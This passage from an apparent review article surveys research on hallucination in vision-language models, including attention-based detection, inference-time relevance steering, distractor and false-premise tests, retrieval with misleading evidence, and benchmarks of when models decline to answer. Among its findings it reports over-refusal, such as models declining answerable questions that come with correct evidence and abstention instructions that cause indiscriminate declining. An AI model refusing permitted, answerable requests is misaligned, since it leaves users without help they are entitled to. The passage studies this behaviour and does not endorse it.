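PAGER improved the mix of sentences in the captions more than it increased the amount of information. The captions also became much longer. On one of the two photograph collections, their average length grew from 257 to 412 tokens, while the number of facts per 100 tokens fell from 5.5 to 3.4. Multiplying these averages gives about 14 facts per caption both before and after training. The same calculation for the other collection gives an increase from 12 to 14.

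### Reliance on the model's own earlier words

The position results don't explain why text drifts away from the image. One possible reason is that as a caption gets longer, the model has more of its own text to continue from and may rely on it more. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Prelim Attention Score to measure this reliance.

The score uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much information each token draws from the tokens before it. The weights for a token add up to 1. They are divided among the image, the user's instruction, a marker at the start of the sequence and the words the model has already written, which Hoang-Xuan and colleagues call the "prelim". For an object word at position k, the score is the weight on those earlier words:

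$$\text{PAS}(k) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{earlier output}} A_h(k,j)$$

A_h(k, j) is the attention from word k to word j in attention head h, and H is the number of heads (attention units that work in parallel) in the model's first layer. A score of 0.6 means 60% of the attention went to the model's own text. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues expect invented objects to have higher scores than real ones.

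They also tested the idea behind the score more directly by estimating how much information the image adds about the next word, once the instruction and the earlier output are known. Ahmed and colleagues used the same kind of quantity for whole answers. A value near zero suggests that the model would have made much the same prediction with another picture. The Los Alamos researchers estimated it by comparing the model's uncertainty given the real image with the uncertainty of its predictions averaged over a set of other images. This takes many extra runs, which the attention score does not require.

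Three 7-billion-parameter models described about 11,000 everyday photographs. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen invented object had a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A useless score would get 50%. The Prelim Attention Score averaged 85.0%, compared with 80.3% for the best existing method, which uses attention to the image. The direct estimate of the image's influence reached 74.5%, and its best variant 82.2%.

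This evidence is correlational, because the experiment measured attention without changing it. Position in the caption could also produce part of the correlation, because a model has more earlier words to attend to late in a caption, where invented objects tend to appear. *IKOD* (2025) found that in eight models, invented objects appeared 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than real objects.

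In the first layer, attention to the instruction separated invented from real objects almost as well as attention to earlier words did (84.7% against 84.8% on COCO photographs), and attention to the start marker reached 83.5%. We would expect this if all these shares of attention partly reflect how much text the model has already written. Comparing invented and real objects at the same position would show how much the score adds beyond position.

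Experiments that change the earlier words in an answer give stronger evidence that those words affect what follows. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) removed invented objects from the second sentence of captions. The following sentences then contained significantly fewer invented objects and more real ones, so some late errors result from early ones. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) tried to separate the effect of context from that of length by keeping the prompt at four sentences while varying how much existing description it contained. It reports more hallucination when the content was incomplete, which length alone would not explain.

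The language prior probably contributes too. Saito and colleagues gave Llama-4 caption sentences paired with randomly chosen images. The model assigned higher probability to the incorrect sentences than to the correct ones, which suggests that the errors fit familiar patterns of text.

*Seeing Or Guessing?*, a laboratory news release (Clark, 2026), suggests that the Prelim Attention Score could eventually support reliability checks in medical imaging and remote sensing. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested the score only on the presence of objects in open-ended descriptions of everyday photographs. The score also cannot flag filler that names no objects, because it is calculated only for object words.

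### Tracing and changing the influence of the image

Attention weights show where a model draws information from, but not how much that information affects the chosen word. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, estimated this with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the model's score for the chosen word and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the units that contributed to it. If z_ji is the contribution of unit j to unit i in the next layer, the relevance Φ_j of unit j is

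$$\Phi_j = \sum_i \frac{z_{ji}}{\sum_k z_{ki}}\,\Phi_i$$

For example, if a unit with a relevance of 0.8 received a contribution of 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get 0.6 and 0.2. Repeating this back to the input gives a relevance for every image and text token. The image's share is the relevance of all image tokens divided by that of all input tokens:

$$\text{Image share} = \frac{\Phi_{\text{image}}}{\Phi_{\text{image}} + \Phi_{\text{text}}}$$

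On 100 questions about objects in photographs, the image's share for LLaVA-1.5 averaged only 0.10. Allouche and Keshet then tried to increase it with a method called LIME (Learning Inference-time Modality Enhancement). Before each new word, LIME makes small changes to the keys and values, the stored vectors that attention compares and combines. It chooses changes that lower the following quantity:

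$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P}\log s_i \;+\; \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}})$$

P is the set of image tokens, and s_i is token i's relevance score after a softmax makes the scores add up to 1. The first part falls as the image tokens gain relevance. The second part, weighted by λ, penalises changes to the model's next-word probabilities. LIME discards its changes after each word and does not alter the model's trained weights.

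For LLaVA-1.5, LIME raised the image's share from 0.10 to 0.17 and average accuracy on POPE, the yes-or-no test of object presence, from 79.8% to 87.9%. The share of detailed captions with an invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but recall also fell, from 75.2% to 72%, so the model may have avoided some errors by mentioning fewer objects. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, and recall rose slightly. LIME also raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on questions about whether a recording contained a certain sound, from 56.2% to 63.4% on the easiest version of the test.

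Allouche and Keshet tested whether relevance affects the answers by changing which tokens gained or lost it while keeping the other settings the same. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE questions.

| Change | Accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | |
| Amplify random tokens | 83.4% | +0.1 |
| Amplify all image tokens (LIME) | 90.4% | +7.2 |
| Amplify only the region with the object | 92.1% | +8.9 |
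| Suppress all image tokens | 82.7% | −0.6 |
| Suppress only the region with the object | 79.8% | −3.4 |

Unlike the attention results, this is causal evidence, because changing the model's internal state changed its answers. The random control also shows that the gain did not come from just any change to that state. But the experiment doesn't establish that low image relevance normally causes hallucinations, since a change can correct an error without reversing its original cause. Suppressing all the image tokens barely affected accuracy, although the penalty on changing the next word may have limited the effect.

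The test is also a poor measure of spurious additions. Allouche and Keshet describe it as covering only objects that were present, so a wrong answer would mean that the model had overlooked something real, and anything that made it answer "yes" more often would raise its score. But their published F1 scores are slightly below accuracy, which is impossible if every correct answer is "yes". The full POPE results include absent objects, so they are better evidence against a simple bias towards "yes". Accuracy on the hardest version rose from 76% to 85.5%.

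LIME slows LLaVA-1.5 by a factor of 6.7 with five rounds of adjustment per word and 9.4 with seven. Its tests count wrong answers and invented objects, so they do not show whether strengthening the image's influence would also replace a vague ending with useful detail.

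## What happens when irrelevant or conflicting material is added to the input?

Most of the tests so far gave a model one image and one neutral question. In ordinary use, the input often includes other material. A photograph may contain something that doesn't belong in the scene, a user may misremember what it shows, and a search system may attach pages unrelated to the question.

| Added material | Example | What a reliable model would do |
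|---|---|---|
| An object that does not fit the scene | A train in a photograph of an office | Report the train |
| A question that contradicts the image | "What color is the ball?", about a surfing dog with no ball in sight | Point out that there is no ball |
| Irrelevant passages or pictures | A user asks what the snake in a photograph eats, and a search system adds pages about other snakes | Ignore the pages, and decline if nothing else supports an answer |
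| The same evidence in another format | A passage arrives as a screenshot instead of as text | Give the same answer |

All of this can happen by accident, unlike the deliberate attacks in the fuzzing tests by Zhou and colleagues. The experiments below imitate accidents, but two of the benchmarks also contain cases chosen for their difficulty, which raises the error rates.

### Objects in unexpected settings

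*ORIC* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,000 yes-or-no questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. Half concern objects that are present but unexpected, and half concern objects that are absent but plausible. The selection works as follows:

- **Present objects.** A program sorts the labelled objects in a photograph by area and treats the larger half as the setting. GPT-5 receives only the names of the objects in the setting and predicts whether each smaller object would appear there. The questions ask about objects for which it predicted "no".
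- **Absent objects.** CLIP finds the most similar other photograph and scores how well the name of each missing object fits it. The questions ask about the objects with the highest scores.

The word "unexpected" describes the first group only loosely. In one published example, the setting consists of a cabinet, a refrigerator and a dining table, and GPT-5 predicted that there would be no apple, banana or orange. Fruit is difficult to predict from such a list, but it is not out of place in a kitchen.

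The table shows how often models answered "no" about a present object (missed) and "yes" about an absent one (invented).

| Model | Missed | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 18.4% | 31.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 18.5% | 32.4% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 61.8% | 8.4% |

The first three models in the table, which have the best overall scores, missed more objects than they invented. Another model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, answered "no" to every question. It had scored 93% on the familiar items in OODBench, so the prompts are more likely than the settings to be the cause.

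The objects that are present in the images come from the smaller half, so size could explain some of the misses. *ORIC* checks this by comparing objects of similar size in its benchmark and in POPE. Size does not explain all of the misses, because GPT-5 found fewer objects in the new benchmark at both sizes: 84% of large objects, compared with 94% in POPE, and 68% of small objects, compared with 78%.

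A smaller experiment kept the same photographs but changed the object in each of 50 POPE questions, for example asking about a vehicle instead of a bat in a baseball photograph. The average F1 of four models fell from at least 96% to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Poor image quality can't explain the drop because the photographs were the same, but the new objects may have been smaller or further away than the old ones.

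Reinforcement learning on 600 questions of this kind reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of invented objects from 15.3% to 10.2%, but its rate of missed objects only from 25.5% to 24.1%. The training evidently did more to stop the model from reporting absent objects that a scene suggests than to help it notice the objects that are there.

### Questions that contradict the image

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, studied questions with a false premise. With T for the question and V for the image, they define three kinds of conflict:

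- **Object conflict:** the question mentions an object that the image lacks, so Obj(T) ⊈ Obj(V). An example is a question about a cat when the image shows only a dog.
- **Attribute conflict:** the objects are present, but the question gives one of them the wrong property, so Attr_T(o) ≠ Attr_V(o). The question may mention a red apple when the apple is green.
- **Relationship conflict:** the objects are present, but the question relates them wrongly, so Rel_T(o₁, o₂) ≠ Rel_V(o₁, o₂). The question may place a cat on the table when it is on the floor.

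The MMMC dataset has 20,000 examples, 2,000 of them for testing. GPT-4o-mini altered real questions about photographs to conflict with the images, and people checked the results. A response counts as a hallucination if it accepts the false premise. The table shows hallucination rates as judged by GPT-4o. "Prompting" means adding a request to check whether the image contains the things mentioned in the question.

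| Model | Original | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 57.0% | – | – |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6% | 84.7% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 20.5% |

Prompting helped two models, made one much worse and had little effect on the others. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that matched the reference in meaning, gave the lowest rate of accepting false details for every model trained with it. False relationships remained the hardest to reject. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2-VL-7B still accepted 39.5% of them, compared with 13.6% of false objects.

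A model may accept a false detail even when it also reports the correct one. Asked what was behind a "blue trolley" that wasn't in the picture, GPT-4o described cyclists behind it and then mentioned an orange trolley in the same answer.

Every test question has a false premise, so a model that rejected every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. As a partial check, Zhang and colleagues ran the trained models on nine general benchmarks. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores changed little on most of them, so it had not learned to reject everything. The test would need matching questions with true premises to measure how often the model wrongly rejects those.

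InstructBLIP's hallucination rate also fell during reinforcement learning, but it began to produce long, repetitive text, and its average quality rating fell from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4.

### Irrelevant pictures and sentences

A model has to correct a false premise but only needs to ignore irrelevant material. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, measured how well models ignore irrelevant pictures as more are added. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions, each about one picture, and added up to five other pictures, excluding any that could themselves support an answer. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters lost an average of 3.7 percentage points of accuracy with one added picture and 13.3 points with five.

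Black pictures of the same size reduced scores by only 0.9 and 3.2 points. So with five added pictures, about three quarters of the drop comes from their content rather than from the length of the input.

A question such as "Where is the wineglass?" is ambiguous when there are six pictures, so the models may have answered from the wrong one. To test this, Huynh and colleagues named the right picture in the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B regained only 2.3 of the 13.1 accuracy points it had lost. It recovered fully when the model itself picked the right picture and the researchers then removed the others.

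They also blocked the flow of information inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Blocking it from the irrelevant pictures to the text, in layers 9 to 17, corrected 47% of the errors the pictures had caused and made 5% of the correct answers wrong. Blocking it between pictures corrected 10% of the errors and made 57% of the correct answers wrong. This is causal evidence that irrelevant pictures interfere partly by changing how the model represents the question.

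Training the model to give similar answer probabilities with and without the extra pictures raised its score by 16 points when five were added. This score counts a question as correct only if the model chooses the right answer at every position where the correct option can be placed.

Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, found smaller losses. When they added an unrelated picture to science questions that had none, GPT-4o lost 0.5 points and the weakest version of InternVL2 lost 5.9. The losses may be smaller because these questions don't require the model to choose between pictures.

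Misleading or irrelevant hints in text usually lowered scores more than added pictures did, with drops of up to 9 points. The effect depended on the type of hint, at least for the reasoning model VL-Rethinker, which lost 3 points with contradictory hints, 1.3 with irrelevant ones and none with complete non sequiturs. On a second dataset of everyday scenes, however, Qwen2-VL lost 10 points with an added picture and 5 with added text.

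In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added random Wikipedia sentences to the input. On POPE, this changed 2.3% to 4.8% of four models' answers and lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points. The models also answered "yes" less often.

To explain this, they measured the model's preference for "yes" as a margin:

$$m = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

If m₀ is the margin without the extra text and m_c the margin with it, the two were related approximately by a straight line:

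$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$$

For LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, so the extra text weakened the model's preferences and pushed them towards "no". The answer stays "yes" only if m₀ is above 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, a probability of 87%. Irrelevant text therefore mainly changes answers the model was already unsure about.

The way added text is introduced can affect answers more than the text itself. When Wang and colleagues presented the same sentences as a caption "possibly related to the image", Qwen2-VL-7B changed 42% of its answers on MME, a broader benchmark, compared with 4.3% without that introduction. The introduction had little effect on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3. It is also false, so the result reflects misinformation as well as distraction.

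Models that reason before answering also make these errors. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) found that visual distractors lowered accuracy without lengthening the reasoning, whereas earlier work on text-only models had found that textual distractors lengthened it. Long reasoning is therefore not a dependable sign that an image has distracted the model. According to *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), reasoning models largely share their base models' response to image damage but differ sharply in how they respond to plausible, irrelevant additions, so a test with blurred images may not predict how well a model ignores clutter.

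### When a search returns the wrong evidence

Many systems search a database for passages or pictures that might help with a question and add them to the prompt. *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when this search goes wrong. Its benchmark, VLM-DeflectionBench, has 2,775 questions that usually require outside knowledge, such as what the reptile in a photograph eats. "Deflection" is the paper's term for a non-answer.

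They tested each model in four conditions: with no added evidence, with correct evidence only, with correct evidence mixed with two distractors, and with misleading evidence only. They prompted the models to abstain when unsure or when the information was insufficient. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, non-answers and wrong answers, in that order, rounded to whole numbers. The first row is the average for the 19 of 20 tested models that appear in the main published results.

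| Model | No evidence | Correct evidence | Mixed evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 / 18 / 74 | 60 / 18 / 23 | 44 / 23 / 33 | 2 / 53 / 45 |
| GPT-5 | 24 / 2 / 75 | 73 / 14 / 13 | 60 / 15 / 26 | 4 / 61 / 35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 / 65 / 28 | 49 / 42 / 9 | 32 / 59 / 9 | 1 / 88 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3 / 5 / 92 | 61 / 5 / 34 | 45 / 5 / 50 | 2 / 14 / 84 |

Moratelli and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, even if the model took it from a misleading passage. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with a person on about 93% of a sample.

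None of these models handled all four conditions well. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 88% of the questions with misleading evidence, but also 42% of those with correct evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-32B rarely declined in any condition. On average, the models declined far more often with misleading evidence than with none. They may be better at detecting that a passage doesn't answer the question than at detecting gaps in their own knowledge.

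The way the questions were chosen makes the models look worse, especially without evidence. The researchers kept a question only if four open models had all answered it wrongly without evidence, and a non-answer did not count as wrong. The benchmark therefore favours questions on which models tend to guess. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was one of the four, which partly explains its 92% rate of wrong answers without evidence. The researchers also removed any distractor that had led one of the four to the right answer, so low accuracy with misleading evidence is partly a result of this filtering.

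Even when the evidence supplied is correct, a model can still need to make an inference to use it. One question about a snake's diet came with a passage about *M. tener*, a coral snake. Mistral-Small-3.1 declined to answer because the passage didn't establish that the snake in the photograph belonged to that species. Two other models recognised a coral snake and answered correctly. Mistral's response is an over-refusal by the benchmark's standard, although its reason for declining was valid.

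More distractors led to more errors. As the number of distractors rose from one to ten, the accuracy of Ovis2-16B fell from 59.8% to 35.9%, and that of Claude Opus 4 from 42.2% to 27.4%. Mistral's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 18.3%, but its rate of non-answers rose only from 52% to 56%, so most of its lost correct answers became wrong answers.

Distracting text was especially disruptive when the correct evidence was a picture. Moratelli and colleagues conclude that misleading text overrides correct visual evidence, but their figures for the small model Keye-1.5 suggest that the text mostly stopped it from answering rather than leading it to a wrong answer. With pictures as distractors, the model answered 9% of questions correctly and 71% wrongly. With text as distractors, it answered 1% correctly and 16% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 83%.

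The instruction to abstain also affected the results, making Mistral decline more often whether or not it had the evidence it needed. With mixed evidence, Mistral answered 57.7% of questions correctly without this instruction, 23.5% with the standard version and 9.2% with the strictest. With misleading evidence, the strictest version raised its rate of non-answers from 57.6% to 98.2%.

### The same passage as text or as a picture

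A search system may supply a passage as plain text or as a scanned page. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested whether the format affects the answers of 13 models. They asked each question five times without a passage and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer, either as text or as an image of that text.

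If F is the share of questions on which the model followed the passage in all three of its attempts, the preference for images is

$$G = \frac{F_{\text{image}} - F_{\text{text}}}{F_{\text{image}} + F_{\text{text}}} \times 100$$

On one of two datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43, which means it followed a passage shown as an image 2.5 times as often as the same passage given as text. GPT-5.4 scored 15, and eight of the 13 models were within 5 points of zero. Format alone made little difference to most models on that dataset but a large difference to a few. The test measures consistency rather than accuracy, and following a passage isn't necessarily right because many of the passages were false.

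Preferences became much stronger when the models received a text and an image that supported different answers. On the same dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored −69 when the image came first and +74 when the text came first. Lee and colleagues call the preferred format essentially arbitrary. But across both datasets, reversing the order changed the preferred format in 14 cases, and in 12 of them the model preferred whichever source came last, closest to the question.

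Some of the apparent preference for text may reflect how easily the model can read the image. When images were prepared for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA prepares them, Qwen2.5-VL's score on the other dataset fell from about 10 to −37, close to LLaVA's own score.

In a test closer to ordinary search, the researchers placed the correct passage among nine irrelevant ones, all in text. When the correct passage was in the middle, turning only that passage into an image raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, by 6.6 points. The image may have helped because it stood out. A real system could not easily do this, since it would first have to know which passage was correct.

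Attempts to make the models more consistent had limited success. Asking GPT-5.4 to consider both sources raised its preference for the image from 2 to 71 when the image came first. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on conflicting evidence reduced its score from 74 to 52 when the text came first, but only changed it from −69 to −67 when the image came first.

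## Do models decline when they should and answer when they can?

In VLM-DeflectionBench, an instruction to abstain made one model decline more often, whether or not it had the evidence it needed. Counting only refusals would have made this look like an improvement. A fair test needs questions that can be answered from the input and questions that can't, and not all early refusal benchmarks included both.

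### Two earlier benchmarks

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, turned ordinary multiple-choice questions about images into 2,095 questions with no right answer. They used three methods:

- **Absent answer:** they removed the correct option.
- **Incompatible answers:** they replaced the options with those of another question.
- **Incompatible image:** they paired the question with a randomly chosen image.

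Each altered question is paired with an ordinary one. The main measure, dual accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the model answers the ordinary question correctly and declines the altered one. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero.

With a prompt designed to raise its score, LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.4% of the ordinary questions correctly, but its dual accuracy was 0.6% when the correct option was missing, so it almost never declined. GPT-4V answered 80% of the ordinary questions correctly and had a dual accuracy of 49%. Adding the option "None of the above" raised LLaVA-1.5's dual accuracy to 38.8% but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's from 53.2% to 29.9%. *Dr. No* (2026) uses the benchmark to test a way of steering models towards abstention.

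*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,158 open-ended questions that are unanswerable because they need context from outside the image, rest on a false premise, ask for a subjective or philosophical judgement, or use a vague reference such as "the thing". The 28 models tested declined only 21.3% of the questions on average. Larger models tended to decline more often, but the correlation between size and refusal rate was weak (0.46). Llama-3.2-90B-Vision declined most often (55.3%) and QVQ-72B, a model of similar size, least often (7.4%).

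The average is low partly because a question stayed in the benchmark only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it. Also, some of the subjective questions have reasonable answers. If someone asks whether a picture of elephants evokes the interconnectedness of living beings, a thoughtful opinion may be more useful than a refusal.

MoHoBench contains only unanswerable questions. After fine-tuning on examples of honest refusals, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined about 99% of its test questions. That result can't show whether the model had learned to recognise missing evidence or to decline regardless of the evidence.

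### Distractions that leave the question answerable

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MMOOC*, used more than 41,000 image-question pairs to test whether models decline unanswerable questions and answer answerable ones. They call unanswerable questions "out-of-context" and answerable questions with a distraction "shifted in-context". The shift is in how the question relates to the image, so the images themselves may resemble a model's training data.

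| Category | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is written on the sign? (It is too blurry to read.) | Decline |
| False premise | What is the dog holding? (There is no dog.) | Decline |
| Uncertain spatial or physical context | Which cup is behind the plate? (The depth is unclear.) | Decline |
| Unclear logic or symbols | What comes next in this pattern? (It shows too few examples.) | Decline |
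| Missing background | What does this gesture mean? (The cultural setting is unknown.) | Decline |
| Misleading premise | What is at the centre of this Picasso painting? (It is a photograph of a clearly visible object.) | Answer |
| Partial answerability | What is the person doing, and what is the weather like? (Only the action is visible.) | Answer the first part |
| Image–question mismatch | What is on the table at this formal dinner? (The table is on a beach.) | Answer |

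A false premise makes a question unanswerable only if the answer depends on it. A question about a dog that isn't in the image has no answer, but a question that wrongly attributes a photograph to a painter can still be answered if it asks what object is shown. The reference answer to the dog question is "I can't answer", so the score for a correction such as "There is no dog" depends on whether the judge accepts it as a refusal.

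Each side has a combined score. For answerable questions, it averages accuracy and a rating of how correct and well supported the response is:

$$S_{\text{answerable}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{Accuracy} + \text{Answer rationality}\right)$$

For unanswerable questions, it averages the share correctly declined and a rating of the explanation:

$$S_{\text{unanswerable}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{Refusal rate} + \text{Refusal rationality}\right)$$

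Three LLM judges (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) gave ratings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, which Zhu and colleagues averaged. On a sample of 2,000 responses, the judges agreed with people on 96.78% of refusals and 89.34% of the rationality ratings, so the refusal rates are the more dependable part of the score.

Wrong answers and refusals both count as inaccurate in the score for answerable questions, so a model that misreads a picture can score the same as one that declines out of caution. *MMPCBench* (2026), another benchmark of flawed inputs, reports a separate rate of unsupported refusals on valid inputs.

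### Results by model and type of question

The table gives combined scores for 13 of the 18 models, averaged over the categories and rounded. "Choice" means multiple choice.

| Model | Unanswerable: yes/no | Unanswerable: choice | Unanswerable: open | Answerable: yes/no | Answerable: choice | Answerable: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 3 | 8 | 56 | 34 | 31 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 13 | 32 | 20 | 76 | 74 | 61 |
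| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34 | 41 | 51 | 79 | 83 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38 | 44 | 31 | 82 | 88 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39 | 36 | 47 | 81 | 91 | 81 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 37 | 48 | 78 | 91 | 83 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 52 | 60 | 69 | 78 | 86 | 73 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 | 53 | 64 | 74 | 87 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 42 | 47 | 78 | 76 | 73 |
| o1 | 61 | 42 | 52 | 77 | 79 | 71 |
| o3 | 32 | 27 | 42 | 73 | 76 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 14 | 12 | 64 | 65 | 45 |
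| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 13 | 27 | 81 | 48 | 30 |

Every model did better on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, usually by a wide margin. The two Gemma models were the most balanced. Averaged over the three formats, Gemma-4-26B scored 60 on unanswerable questions and 79 on answerable ones. Qwen3.5-27B was better at answering (84) but much worse at declining (41).

Beyond a certain size, larger models did not do better. Qwen3-VL improved greatly between 2 and 8 billion parameters, but the 30-billion-parameter version declined less reliably than the 8-billion one and answered about equally well. Qwen3.5-122B and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B had nearly the same averages for both declining and answering. The newer reasoning model o3 did worse than its predecessor, o1.

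The question format mattered as much as the choice of model. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 77 on questions with uncertain spatial or physical context when they were multiple-choice, but only 23 when they were yes-or-no and 20 when they were open. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the options give models useful clues. The pattern was different for false premises, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 86 on open questions and 22 on multiple-choice ones, perhaps because a list of options implies that one is right.

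Among answerable questions, partially answerable ones were the hardest category in open form. A model must answer one half of the question and acknowledge that it can't answer the other, which few of the earlier benchmarks required. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 72, and o3 scored 44.

These comparisons are less precise than the size of the benchmark suggests. Nearly all the published accuracy and refusal rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be if each came from only 50 questions. The margin of error would then be up to 14 percentage points for a single category and about 6 for the average refusal rate over five categories. LLaVA-1.5 would still stand out as weak and the Gemma models as strong, but many of the smaller differences would fall within the margin of error.

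### Models that helped to build the test

GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen3.5-122B helped write the questions. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 then filtered them, keeping a generated question only if all three agreed on whether it could be answered. People checked the remaining questions. All four models were also among those tested.

The filter should favour GPT-4o, o1 and o3, because it removed questions on which their verdicts differed. That advantage may have contributed to o1's lead over the other closed models, although Gemma-4-26B scored higher than o1 on average without it.

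The filter also makes the low refusal rates more surprising, because GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had presumably identified most of the unanswerable questions as such when asked directly. When asked to answer the same questions, they declined only 40%, 48% and 31% of them, respectively. This suggests that a model can often recognise missing evidence when told to check for it, yet still answer when not told to check.

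*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports a similar gap. Three frontier models answered nearly all of its unanswerable questions under standard prompts, but a strongly worded instruction to abstain raised one score from 1% to 41%. As in VLM-DeflectionBench, some of this increase may come from indiscriminate abstention.

### Why some strong models score low on both sides

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had low scores on both unanswerable and answerable questions. Declining too often or too rarely would lower only one of these scores. Several details in the appendix suggest that the low scores are at least partly due to how the models were prompted or how their responses were processed.

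Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81 on answerable yes-or-no questions, among the best results, but only 30 on answerable open questions, slightly below LLaVA-1.5. On questions with a misleading premise, its accuracy was 82% in yes-or-no form and 22% in open form. The low open-question scores are unexpected because Claude handled the images well in yes-or-no form and LLaVA-1.5 is a far weaker model. Claude declined only 24% of the unanswerable open questions, so general over-refusal doesn't explain the drop.

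Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 19% of the unanswerable questions, but its average rating for refusal rationality was only 10%. Every other model's average rating was higher than its refusal rate, since a response can acknowledge some uncertainty without declining. Cut-off responses or refusals without a reason could explain Gemini's result.

Gemini and Claude both did much better when Zhu and colleagues paired existing benchmark questions with the wrong images. Gemini declined 82% of the open questions and 73% of the multiple-choice ones, close to o1's 87% and 72%. Claude declined 70% and 66%. *MMOOC* does not give the evaluation prompts, the limits on response length or the rules for extracting answers, so the cause of the two models' low scores is unknown, and the scores are weak evidence of poor judgement.

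Answer extraction may have affected other models too. On yes-or-no questions with a mismatched description, GPT-4o scored 58% for accuracy but 86% for answer rationality. Even if every response marked correct received a full rationality rating, those marked wrong would have averaged 67%, so the judges evidently approved of many of them.

The wrong-image test is flawed in the yes-or-no format, where Qwen3-VL-8B declined 2% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 94%. The questions come from MME, which often asks whether something is in the picture, and "no" is a correct answer to such a question for almost any random image. Miyai and colleagues excluded these questions from their benchmark for this reason, but *MMOOC* does not mention doing so.

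Another test left out the images. Gemma-4-26B declined 92% of the questions, o1 78%, LLaVA-1.5 10% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4%. Across all 18 models, these rates correlate at about 0.7 with the scores on unanswerable questions. This may be because the wording of some questions reveals that they have no answer, or because some models decline more readily in general. But declining is also the right response to a missing image, so this test can't distinguish a shortcut from good judgement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rate is consistent with Asadi and colleagues' finding that a related model, Gemini-3-Pro, described images it had never received, so its tendency to answer when it should decline is probably at least partly real.

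### What prompting and training changed

Zhu and colleagues tried different prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B. An explicit instruction to refuse unanswerable questions improved its results on those but worsened them on answerable ones. A prompt to reason step by step gave a better balance, possibly because the model checked the question's premise before answering. o1 outperformed the other models when there were no misleading instructions but lost much of that advantage when the researchers added them.

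They also trained three small models on examples of good responses. The table shows the results before and after this supervised fine-tuning. MMStar is a general test of image understanding.

| Model | Accuracy, answerable | Refusal rationality, unanswerable | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 76% → 90% | 14.5% → 27% | 64.2% → 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82% → 84% | 43% → 49.5% | 65.1% → 61.4% |
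| InternVL3-2B | 82% → 80% | 27.5% → 41% | 60.8% → 56.4% |

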